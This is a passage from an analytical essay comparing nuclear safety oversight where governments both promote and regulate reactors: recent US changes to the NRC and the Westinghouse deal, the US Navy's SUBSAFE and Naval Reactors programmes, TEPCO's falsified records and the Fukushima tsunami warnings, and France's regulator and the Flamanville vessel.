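The deadlines put financial pressure on the regulator. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order requires a fixed cap on those fees. If a difficult review runs long, the NRC cannot bill the applicant for the extra work.

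In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said the president had given no cause. Any commissioner thinking of ruling against a reactor the White House wants now has to consider the risk of being fired too, whatever the 1974 act says about removal.

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal, published in July, that covers almost every stage of a plant's life, from choosing a site to dismantling the reactor. On 22 October, the commission finalised its first major reactor rule under the order, which lets companies support their applications with data from reactors demonstrated by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. Trump had asked the NRC not to revisit risks that those departments had already addressed.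 The final rule gives the commission more discretion than that, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026), because applicants must still show that they meet all of the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety.

In November the NRC also narrowed the advisory committee's work to safety-significant issues, such as first-of-a-kind designs and emerging problems. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The Detroit breeder would still qualify for review today. The danger of meltdown in larger reactors, which the committee was the first to raise in the 1960s, is a harder case because it arose in a familiar type of reactor. The committee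 could probably review such a danger as an emerging problem, but someone would have to recognise it first.

### The Westinghouse agreement

On 28 October 2025 Westinghouse and its owners, Brookfield and Cameco, announced a partnership with the US government to build at least $80 billion of Westinghouse reactors. The government's financial interest takes effect only once it makes a final investment decision and signs binding agreements for reactors worth that much, according to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield, Cameco team with US government for AP1000 deployment*.

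The government would then receive 20% of any cash that Westinghouse pays out beyond the first $17.5 billion. According to Hogan Lovells' *US government announces game changing nuclear partnership with Westinghouse, Brookfield and Cameco*, the government can also make Westinghouse sell shares to the public if, by 2029, investors are likely to value the company at $30 billion or more. The government's interest would then become a warrant, a right to buy shares, covering 20% of the company's value above $17.5 billion. At a valuation of $30 billion, the warrant would cover $2.5 billion of shares (20% of $12.5 billion). At $60 billion, it would cover $8.5 billion.

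Cameco's chief executive, Tim Gitzel, welcomed the effect on the government's incentives. He expected the government to use all its tools to support Westinghouse reactors, "including financial, regulatory, policy and diplomatic support", according to Mining Weekly's *Cameco shares surge on US nuclear partnership* (2025). Financial and diplomatic support are ordinary industrial policy, but the government is not supposed to be able to promise regulatory support, because the NRC has to judge each application on its safety.

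The government has since become more involved. In June 2026 the Energy Department conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans for parts for up to ten of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). In October the Commerce Department outlined a non-binding $120 billion framework with South Korea that includes six AP1000s. Westinghouse filed for a public share offering in July, according to Camacho's *US nuclear giant Westinghouse files for IPO* (2026).

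### Promoter and regulator again?

The US government is again promoting reactors that it also regulates. Unlike the AEC, it also stands to profit from one company's sales. The Commerce and Energy Departments deal with Westinghouse, while the NRC, a separate agency with no stake in the company, decides on licences. But the president directs the two departments and has shown that he will also rewrite the NRC's mission and dismiss its members. The 1974 law that separated promotion from regulation is still in force, but the separation is much weaker than it was.

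It is too early to tell whether this has made reactors less safe. The clearest evidence would come from a case where the NRC's staff wanted an expensive change to a Westinghouse plant and the commissioners had to choose between the change and the deadline.

The AEC's leaders knew that a serious accident could ruin the industry they were trying to build, but they withheld the results of the cooling tests when publishing them threatened to slow it down. Supporters of the new arrangement can argue that a government with money in Westinghouse has more reason to prevent accidents, since a meltdown would destroy much of the company's value, but the AEC's example suggests that this may not be enough to stop it from withholding safety findings.

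## Submarine builders: the US Navy as buyer and safety authority

The US Navy orders nuclear submarines, sends its own sailors to sea in them and decides whether they are safe. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, it both promotes a technology and judges its hazards. It also depends on only two companies to build the submarines, General Dynamics Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, and Newport News is its sole builder of aircraft carriers, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). The Navy has enforced strict rules against flooding since 1963, despite these reasons to expect leniency, and no submarine certified under the rules has sunk.

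### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern US coast. All 129 people on board died, including 17 civilians. Investigators never established the exact cause. In 2003 Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was responsible for the Navy's submarine safety standards, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

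The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. They found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints would have been substandard, but the submarine went back to sea.

One or more joints probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could still have surfaced by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture probably froze in the air pipes and blocked them.

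### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and to bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other offices handle fire, weapons and the reactor. A manual and a set of diagrams mark the "SUBSAFE boundary", which includes only the structures, systems and components that matter for those two tasks. The Navy writes the requirements for everything inside the boundary into the construction contract.

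For a pipe joint inside the boundary, for example, the builder has to show that it bought the correct metal and installed it in the correct place. The worker who makes the joint signs a record of the work, another record gives the test results, and someone independent reviews both. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence" and keeps them for the life of the submarine. If the evidence is missing, the Navy will not certify the joint, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. Anyone who later opens the system for repairs has to sign for the new work and re-establish the evidence.

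The Navy then audits both the organisation and the ship. In a functional audit, its inspectors visit a shipyard or engineering office, review its procedures and watch work in progress. In a certification audit, they check a sample of a finished submarine's records and installed equipment. A Navy supervising office assigned to each contractor monitors it between audits.

Three separate offices have to agree before a new submarine sails. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. The technical authority, an engineering office, sets the standards and alone can approve departures from them. A safety and quality office runs the audits. Even when running late, the programme manager can choose only among options the engineers have found acceptable. Before sea trials, the manager presents the evidence in front of the other two offices, and any of the three can halt certification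 until someone resolves the problem. The Navy reviews the submarine again after the trials before letting it operate without restrictions.

The separation between buying and safety is not complete. The executive in charge of buying submarines gives the final signature on a new one. According to NASA (2003), which studied the Navy's methods in detail, if that executive and the engineers cannot agree, the dispute goes to an assistant secretary of the Navy who is also responsible for acquisition, though such appeals were rare.

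In the mid-1980s, after a series of faults in SUBSAFE components, reviewers found that past success had made people in the SUBSAFE programme complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy made the safety and quality office independent only in September 1985, 22 years after the programme began.

### Naval Reactors

A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, controls the Navy's nuclear power plants from design to disposal. Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the director's powers in an executive order, which Congress later wrote into law. The director is a four-star admiral who also holds a senior post in the Energy Department and serves for eight years, according to NR-HA's *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*. Eight years is the longest fixed term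 in the US military. A director is therefore likely to still be in office when a bad decision causes trouble, and a contractor who dislikes a ruling faces a long wait for a successor.

In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and another 240 in field offices. NASA found that Naval Reactors had between 6 and 20 representatives at each shipyard. They usually watched work unannounced, on any of the three daily shifts, and could stop an unsafe operation. The civilian nuclear regulator's resident inspectors have similar access to power plants, but the Navy's representatives work for the customer, which also approved the design.

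Naval Reactors relied on only 30 to 35 critical suppliers. Many of its key contractors were nearly captive, because so much of what they made was for the nuclear Navy. Inspectors from the Pentagon's contract management agency checked the critical suppliers' work, but Naval Reactors had these inspectors picked individually and gave them their technical instructions.

Its control continues after delivery. The director personally interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor and authorises each new reactor's first start-up. Most reactor operators must requalify every two years, and an examining board tests each ship's engineering department annually. Captains of nuclear-powered ships write to the director at least once a quarter.

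### The safety record

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. The Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan testified that the programme would not have prevented the sinking. NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, repeated in a later article that no certified submarine had sunk.

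The comparison probably makes the programme look somewhat more effective than it was. It uses losses per year rather than per submarine or per day at sea, and submarine design improved for other reasons too. But the fall in losses is large, and it came soon after the Navy changed its rules.

By 2003 naval reactors had run for more than 5,400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without what the Navy counts as a reactor accident. That record is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, which would mean an accident about every 17 years across the 103 reactors the Navy then had. The count also leaves out the Thresher, whose reactor shut down when the crew needed power to reach the surface.

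After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, investigators compared NASA's safety practices with the Navy's. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA waived its requirements more easily than the Navy did, and that shuttle managers had to weigh safety against cost and schedule. It credited both SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors with keeping technical authority separate from programme management, and recommended that NASA establish an independent technical authority.

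NASA's own comparison, which Navy officials helped to verify, gave a different account of Naval Reactors, in which engineers and project officers all reported to one director, who settled their disputes. In this respect Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. If that account is right, a separate technical authority cannot fully explain the Navy's record, because Naval Reactors did well without one. The comparison also found that the Navy set requirements its builders could meet and enforced them, while NASA set some that it knew were unachievable and expected to grant waivers.

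Some of the praise came from people close to the programme. According to NR-HA's *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, the board's executive secretary had spent 33 years at Naval Reactors headquarters, and five members of its support team also came from the naval nuclear programme. Few outsiders see enough to disagree, because most of the technical requirements are classified and regular outside safety reviews cover only new reactor designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission carries out these reviews with its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

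Congress's auditors provided a more independent check in the early 1990s. They spent 14 months examining environmental, health and safety practices at the programme's laboratories and sites, with full access to staff and records, and found "no significant deficiencies". They did not inspect submarines at sea. After the Columbia space shuttle accident, the nuclear security agency that includes Naval Reactors reviewed its own safety management. It left Naval Reactors out because of its "recognized strong safety program", according to a document published by DNFSB (2004), the board that oversees defence nuclear sites. One lesson of the review was that managers must guard against "being conditioned by success".

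### Thirty years of false steel tests

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, supplied substandard steel parts for Navy submarines for 30 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*. Its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified results to hide that steel had failed its strength tests. She did this for more than 240 productions of steel, about half the castings that the foundry's owner, Bradken, made for the Navy (Department of Defense, 2022). Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength submarine steel. Both submarine yards used its castings in hulls (Johnson, 2020).

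The Navy's system of proof depends on honest records. An auditor who compared Thomas's results with the standard would have seen only passing results. Retesting the metal would have been a much better check. With half the castings affected, an independent laboratory that retested five at random would have had about a 97% chance of picking at least one bad casting.

In May 2017 a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered test cards. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020), Bradken itself reported the falsification to the government. In June 2020 Bradken paid $10,896,924 and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would avoid a conviction if it kept to the terms. Thomas pleaded guilty to major fraud.

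The payment comes to about $45,000 for each falsified production, which is small given the danger to submarine crews. The Navy's need for the steel may have helped Bradken, but prosecutors had other reasons to be lenient. The company had come forward, and the Department of Justice said court filings showed no evidence that its managers knew of the falsification before 2017. A foundry with many competitors might therefore have received similar terms.

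### Faulty welds at Newport News

In September 2024 Newport News told the Navy and the Justice Department about faulty welds on submarines and aircraft carriers. Its owner, HII, admitted that some welders "knowingly circumvented certain welding procedures" but ruled out malicious intent, according to Air Force Times. The Navy identified faulty welds on three ships in service, all in noncritical components, and began examining welds on 23 more ships under construction or in maintenance.

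Fabey reported in *Shipbuilders, US Navy to assess amount of rework needed* that investigations later found about two dozen of the 1,700 welders at Newport News had skipped a preheating step. The yard had had weld problems before. According to Fein, when Northrop Grumman owned it, weak welds forced the Navy to tie up its first three Virginia-class submarines.

The Navy and HII both referred the 2024 faulty-weld case to the Justice Department (*Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard*, 2024). The Navy had no other shipyard from which to order an aircraft carrier, whatever prosecutors decided.

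Employees, not government inspectors, discovered both the false steel tests and the faulty welds. HII thanked the workers who reported the welds for their "honesty and bravery". A few dozen government inspectors cannot watch 1,700 welders, so even a customer with staff permanently in the yard depends on workers who are willing to report one another or themselves.

### Why the Navy could be strict

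The Navy bears the loss when a submarine sinks, and its contractors share some of the danger. Sullivan said that many designers and senior managers, including contractors' own, routinely sail on sea trials. This must make them more careful, but it cannot by itself explain the safety record. The Navy bore the same losses before 1963, when a submarine sank every three years, and it still let the Thresher sail after one in seven of the tested joints had proved substandard. NASA's own astronauts were also at risk, and it still lost crews.

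The Navy also pays for the safety it demands. Naval Reactors covers the costs of its three main contractors and adds a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so the contractors have little to gain by skipping a test or finishing early. The AEC's safety limits, by contrast, raised costs for the utilities it needed to keep ordering reactors. The Navy's arrangement is weaker further down the supply chain, where key component makers typically work for a fixed price and the cost of a rejected part can come out of their profit.

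The Navy's engineering expertise seems to matter most. In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's safety work to a single contractor. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, experienced engineers changed jobs, NASA came to depend on contractors for technical support, and the shuttle programme cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Both NASA and Naval Reactors relied on a few contractors for dangerous machines, but Naval Reactors kept hundreds of engineers who could tell when a contractor was wrong, and it did better. The comparison is imperfect, because naval reactors are designed to fail slowly and a shuttle can fail in seconds.

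That expertise is expensive to maintain. In August 2003 the board described SUBSAFE as "relatively immune to budget pressures". Two months later Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that compulsory staff cuts were continuing. He worried that the command would soon be unable to check submarine construction properly. At NASA, the harm from the 1996 changes had taken several years to become apparent.

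## Nuclear power in Japan and France: the same dependence under different regulators

Japan and France both import most of their oil and gas, and after the oil shocks of the 1970s both built dozens of reactors to reduce those imports. By 2010 Japan had 54 reactors and France had 58. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was Japan's largest utility. The French state owned most of EDF, which ran all of France's power reactors, and most of Areva, which made many of their main parts.

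Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement close to the dual mandate that the United States had abandoned in 1974. France made its regulator independent in 2006. The comparison is imperfect because reactors supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity and less than a third of Japan's, so France had more to lose by closing them.

### TEPCO's false inspection records

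In the late 1980s and early 1990s, inspectors found cracks in steel parts inside TEPCO's reactors, many of them in the shroud, the cylinder around the core. TEPCO concealed or misreported the cracks. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, counted 29 suspect repair records at eight reactors in three plants.

In September 2002, TEPCO described how it had handled cracks found in 1989 in a steam dryer, which removes water from the steam before it reaches the turbine. The company told the ministry about the serious cracks a month after finding them, left out the others and falsified the date of discovery to match the date of its report. It repaired three cracks by underwater welding and kept no record of the work. For some other cracks, the Japanese version of the inspection report omitted signs of damage that the English version mentioned.

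An employee of a General Electric subsidiary that inspected the reactors wrote to the ministry's regulators with his allegations on 3 July 2000, giving his name and address. Late that year the regulators passed his name to TEPCO, against government policy, according to sources quoted in The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). The ministry did not contact General Electric about the allegations until October 2001, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO had destroyed its copies of some of the records a year after the inspections, so the ministry had to get them from General Electric.

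The public found out at the end of August 2002, more than two years after the letter. Modern Power Systems suggested that the ministry had been working quietly with TEPCO to reconcile the records with the real state of the reactors. *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* cites a report in the Daily Yomiuri, a Japanese newspaper, that the ministry had conspired to hide the information. On either account, the ministry let TEPCO keep running reactors that might be cracked, without telling the people who lived near them.

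After the story came out, TEPCO's president, Nobuya Minami, announced his resignation, and the company agreed to shut five reactors for government inspections, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*. In 2003 all 17 of its reactors were temporarily out of service (Shorrock 2011). Japan could evidently manage without its largest nuclear fleet for a while, so the regulator's earlier silence is hard to explain by the need for electricity alone.

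In January 2007 TEPCO admitted to nearly 200 more falsifications, which it had made between 1977 and 2002 to pass compulsory inspections. The three-year time limit for punishing them had expired, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

### The tsunami warnings

The Fukushima Daiichi plant stood 10 metres above sea level. In 2002 TEPCO calculated that the highest tsunami there would reach 5.4 to 5.7 metres. It used a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that assumed no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima. Five months later the government's earthquake research body concluded that one could occur anywhere along that stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima.

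The regulator was by now the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which the ministry had set up in 2001. In 2006 it told utilities to check their plants against stricter earthquake guidelines that also covered tsunamis. Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* uses evidence from later trials to reconstruct what happened inside the company. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary recalculated the tsunami height using the government's assumption and got a result of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO's civil engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall.

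On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to keep the old estimate for the time being and ask the Society of Civil Engineers to research the question. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami engineers, testified that he "lost heart". His colleague Toshiaki Sakai saw the decision as "buying time". TEPCO later said that it did not ask the Society to develop the necessary earthquake model until June 2009. That summer the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami protection, and management rejected that too.

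TEPCO has defended itself by calling the 15.7-metre figure a trial calculation based on hypothetical assumptions, since there was no agreed model of an earthquake off Fukushima. The uncertainty was real, but one of the engineers, Toshimichi Kaneto, testified that nothing in the technical evidence could overturn the government's assessment, and he expected the Society's research to confirm the need for protection.

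NISA knew some of this. In June 2009, a tsunami expert warned one of its working groups about the Jogan tsunami, which struck north-eastern Japan in 869. TEPCO's timeline, *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, shows that the company briefed NISA on the tsunami in August and September 2009 and again in March 2011. A NISA official later said he had told the company that it needed to respond quickly if its figures were correct, but NISA ordered no immediate action.

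On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant lost power, three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people fled. Muto's decision had come 31 months earlier, and it isn't certain that TEPCO could have finished a seawall in that time. Watertight doors and batteries on higher ground would have been much quicker to install. A Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other executives of criminal negligence in 2019, and the acquittals were upheld on appeal.

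### Collusion or incompetence?

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the first independent commission in its history to investigate the disaster. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC) concluded in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

Part of its evidence concerned station blackout, the total loss of power that later destroyed the Fukushima reactors. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government on safety standards, told the utilities that they need not plan for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. The NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get documents from NISA after the agency failed to answer several requests.

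The inquiry also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk but gave it no specific instructions. NISA had also learned of measures that American plants adopted after the 2001 terrorist attacks to keep reactors cool without normal power, but it did not pass them on. TEPCO resisted new rules through the utilities' trade association, partly because the rules might help people suing to close its plants.

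A separate government inquiry put more weight on the regulator's lack of skill. *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (Investigation Committee, 2011) found that NISA had been too busy with administration and with problems at another TEPCO plant to build up its expertise. The committee also reported that the government left preparations for a meltdown to the companies because it had argued in court that its existing rules made reactors safe enough. If it made such preparations mandatory, opponents could say the old rules had been inadequate. The companies' programmes covered equipment failures and human error but not earthquakes or tsunamis.

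Officials put the chance of core damage at about one in a million per reactor per year. With 54 reactors, that would mean one damaged core roughly every 18,500 years.

The two explanations are fairly compatible. A regulator with few experts has to rely on the companies for its reasoning, as the Pentagon did when it asked AT&T what a break-up would do to the telephone network. But a lack of expertise can't explain why officials revealed an informant's name, or why they asked utilities to write the case against a safety rule. The finding of collusion is well supported, though it probably exaggerates how deliberate some of the neglect was.

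### A new regulator and an idle plant

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The government had meanwhile taken a majority stake in TEPCO to keep it solvent. The new regulator therefore oversaw a company whose majority owner, the state, wanted it to earn money.

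TEPCO's best hope of earning it was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station, on the coast of Niigata prefecture. In 2020 an employee there used someone else's identity card without permission, and the NRA also learned that some of the equipment protecting the plant against intruders had stopped working. In March 2021 it gave the security failures a provisional "red" rating, the worst of four, and suspended the inspections TEPCO needed before loading fuel into unit 7.

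On 14 April 2021 Japan's nuclear regulator prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant until further inspections had confirmed improvements (World Nuclear News, *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*). This stopped TEPCO from running the reactors without formally taking away its licence. The Independent's *TEPCO's operational ban is lifted* describes the order as unprecedented and the plant as the only one TEPCO could still use.

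The order lasted about two years and eight months. On 27 December 2023 the NRA lifted it and reaffirmed its 2017 judgement that TEPCO was fit to operate a nuclear plant, according to JAIF, the industry's association. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which opposes nuclear power, asked whether the NRA was qualified to make that decision (*Operational Ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Lifted*, 2023).

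The NRA's ban delayed the benefits of restarting the plant but did not reduce Japan's existing electricity supply. The plant had been idle since the nationwide shutdown after Fukushima, and Japan had been importing fuel for years to replace its output.

TEPCO restarted unit 6 in early 2026, during a global oil crisis, while Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pressing for more reactors. By June, only 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted (Yamaguchi, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, 2026). Unit 7 will start more than a year later than planned because TEPCO is late in building its anti-terrorism facility, a backup from which staff could keep the reactor cool after an attack (Haberler, *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek*, 2026). In November, TEPCO said it was revising the construction schedule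 for both units' facilities after workers found uneven concrete (日本時事新聞, *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ*, 2026).

Before accepting the restart, Niigata prefecture asked the national government to confirm seven points. A progress report it received on 20 November 2026 showed that work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters and that none of the improvements at 88 places on evacuation routes was complete (日本時事新聞, *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告*, 2026). The NRA's safety reviews don't cover evacuation, so it could approve the reactor before the routes were improved.

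### France's independent authority

A 2006 law in France placed nuclear safety under the Autorité de Sûreté Nucléaire (ASN), an independent administrative authority. Five commissioners ran it on non-renewable six-year terms. The president of the Republic chose three of them, and the heads of the two houses of parliament chose one each. Ministers could not give the commissioners instructions, even though the state was the main shareholder in the companies ASN regulated. A separate public institute, IRSN, supplied much of the technical analysis.

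In 2005, before the law was passed, the regulator gave its first warning about the problem that later tested this arrangement. Laponche and Labrousse (2026), both critics of the French nuclear programme, recall in *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid* that it alerted EDF to serious quality problems at Creusot Forge, a steelworks that made reactor parts. Creusot Forge went on to make the domed lid and bottom of the pressure vessel for Flamanville 3, a new type of large reactor on the Normandy coast.

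### The Flamanville vessel

A pressure vessel holds the reactor's core and its hot, high-pressure water. The plant's safety case assumes the vessel cannot break, so the designers included nothing to limit the consequences if it did. The steel must therefore be tough enough to stop a crack from spreading.

When a large block of steel cools, carbon collects in some parts of it. The manufacturer is supposed to remove those parts, because too much carbon makes steel less tough. At the end of 2014, tests on a similar dome showed that Creusot had not removed enough. The carbon content reached 0.32% in places, against an expected maximum of 0.22%, according to IRSN's *Note on the assessment of the serviceability of the closure head* (2017). Areva ran these tests only after it had built the actual domes into the vessel and the vessel was in place at Flamanville, as Greenpeace (2016) pointed out.

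Areva, EDF and ASN made the anomaly public in April 2015. French rules allowed Areva to prove by other means that the steel was tough enough, and that December ASN accepted its proposed approach with reservations. Areva then tested other domes made in the same way. ASN had most of the tests done in laboratories independent of Areva, appointed outside organisations to monitor them, and asked for more evidence in September 2016.

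Areva's argument depended on the size of any cracks, the toughness of the steel and the stresses on it. In the standard calculation, the stress intensity at the tip of a crack is *K* = *Y*σ√(π*a*), where *a* is the crack's depth, σ is the stress and *Y* depends on the crack's shape. The crack spreads if *K* exceeds the steel's toughness, so the deepest crack the steel can tolerate is proportional to the square of its toughness. If extra carbon made the steel 20% less tough, the tolerable depth would fall by 36%, because 0.8² = 0.64. Weaker steel can still be safe, but only if someone can be sure it contains no large cracks.

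Areva inspected both domes and found no flaw above the detection limit. IRSN did its own strength calculations and reached compatible results. On 10 October 2017 ASN ruled that the vessel could go into service, even though it had failed its technical qualification and Areva had "inadequately assessed" a known risk (ASN 2017).

The approval requires EDF to inspect the bottom dome regularly for cracks in the first 20 millimetres below both surfaces. ASN could not confirm that similar inspections of the lid were possible, so it barred the use of the lid after 31 December 2024. A new lid would take about seven years to make, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says Flamanville 3 is safe to start*. EDF had hoped to avoid the replacement by proving that it could inspect the old lid well enough (World Nuclear News' *EDF 'aims to prove' Flamanville 3 reactor cap can stay*).

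The deadline then slipped. Flamanville was supposed to start in 2018 but did not achieve its first chain reaction until 3 September 2024, and ASN let EDF keep the old lid until the reactor's first full inspection. The new lid arrived in June 2026, and EDF planned to shut the reactor on 26 September for nearly a year to install it and carry out thousands of other jobs (Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026)). Even with the extension, EDF got about two years of operation under the old lid, compared with the roughly six that ASN's original ruling would have allowed.

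### Creusot's records and the shutdowns of 2016

The carbon problem led Areva to search Creusot's archives. In 2016 it reported irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files, some dating from the 1960s. ASN made Areva repeat certain tests and inspections on the parts of the Flamanville vessel made at Creusot, while outside organisations watched. The results agreed with the originals. In the United States, by contrast, the Navy's auditors relied on a foundry's own steel tests for decades.

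ASN also asked EDF to look for excess carbon in reactors that were already running. The steam generators of 18 of them contained suspect steel. Creusot had forged the parts for six, and Japan Casting and Forging Corporation had forged those for the other 12. In October 2016 ASN ordered EDF to check five reactors within three months instead of waiting for their next planned shutdowns. These and other checks, along with routine maintenance, left around 20 of France's 58 reactors out of service at one point that autumn.

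EDF's nuclear output fell about 8%, from 417 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 384 in 2016. Wholesale prices jumped, and the grid operator warned of tight electricity supplies that winter. EDF restarted most of the reactors after the checks. Fessenheim 2, where ASN had suspended the certificate of a steam generator because of Creusot's records, stayed shut until 2018.

### Did ASN have a choice at Flamanville?

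ASN's defenders can point to decisions that inconvenienced the companies it regulates. It held up approval for two and a half years, made Areva test other domes, and insisted on a new lid that EDF did not want. In 2016 it closed working reactors just before winter, whereas a regulator that was merely protecting EDF would have found reasons to wait until spring.

But by the time ASN saw the carbon results, rejecting the vessel would have meant removing it from a nearly finished reactor or abandoning the reactor. The project's estimated cost had already risen from €8 billion in 2012 to €10.5 billion, and rejection would have added further delays and billions of euros, as Enerdata's *Flamanville EPR vessel will be fit for service until 2024 (France)* noted. ASN required EDF to replace the removable lid but accepted inspections of the bottom, which EDF could not remove. The distinction had a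 technical basis, because EDF could inspect the bottom but not the lid. ASN therefore never had to decide what to do if neither could be inspected.

ASN's review looks honest, and IRSN's calculations are good evidence that ASN did not just accept Areva's conclusions. ASN made its mistake earlier. Although it had warned about Creusot in 2005, it did not require Areva to finish the tests that would qualify the vessel's steel before installing the vessel. If it had, and had then rejected the domes, Areva would have had to make two new forgings, but the whole reactor would not have been at risk. The commissioners' independence left them free to reject the domes, but by 2015 doing so had become extremely expensive.

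### Merging the regulator with its experts

In February 2023 the French government proposed merging ASN with IRSN. The National Assembly rejected the merger that spring, but parliament passed a new bill in 2024, and the combined authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

Supporters of merging ASN and IRSN wanted quicker decisions as EDF prepared to build a new series of reactors. They argued that one body could use scarce specialists better and would not have to pass files back and forth. Opponents, including many IRSN employees, feared that experts would adapt their advice to what their own commissioners wanted to decide. IRSN had published its opinions separately, so outsiders could see when ASN departed from them. Opponents also thought it was a bad time to reorganise, since specialists might leave just as the workload grew.

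The Flamanville case partly supports both sides. ASN and IRSN wrote three joint reports on the vessel between 2015 and 2017, so they were already working closely together. But IRSN also did its own calculations and published its own note, and Areva's critics had more reason to trust a result from a second institution. The 2024 law is meant to preserve this independent check by requiring ASNR to separate the people who assess a case from those who decide it, although both groups have the same employer.

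ASNR has not yet become noticeably more lenient with EDF. In November 2026 it told the company to provide better evidence that its method of strengthening the ground would work at Gravelines, a coastal site near Dunkirk where EDF plans two reactors (Boursorama's *EPR2 à Gravelines* (2026)). A month earlier it had sought an independent firm to review EDF's environmental study for the same project (La Lettre's *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines* (2026)). Both are early steps, and ASNR has not yet had to deal with a defect in something EDF has already built.

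### How much independence explains

Japan before and after 2012 is in some ways a better comparison than Japan and France, because the country and the company, TEPCO, stayed the same. The old regulator learned of false records and did not disclose them for two years. The new one found security failures and barred TEPCO from operating its only usable plant. Independence probably helped, but the accident had also made leniency politically dangerous, and banning an idle plant is much easier than shutting down a working one. ASN's checks in 2016 are stronger evidence that independence matters, because they reduced an electricity supply that France was using.

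The regulators also differed in expertise. ASN could ask IRSN to recalculate the strength of a vessel, whereas NISA had trouble keeping up with the companies it regulated. An independent NISA with the same staff might still have missed the tsunami danger, or at least struggled to argue with TEPCO about it. Publicity mattered too. Even the old Japanese system imposed heavy costs on TEPCO in 2002 and 2003, once newspapers had the story. In France, ASN announced the carbon problem years before it reached a decision.

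State ownership seems to have mattered less. The French state owned most of EDF and Areva when ASN closed reactors, and the Japanese state owned most of TEPCO when the NRA banned it from moving fuel. TEPCO was a private company when it falsified its records and put off building a seawall.

The NRA may soon face a harder decision than the one it made in 2021. The anti-terrorism facility for unit 6 is also behind schedule, and that reactor is now producing electricity during an oil crisis.

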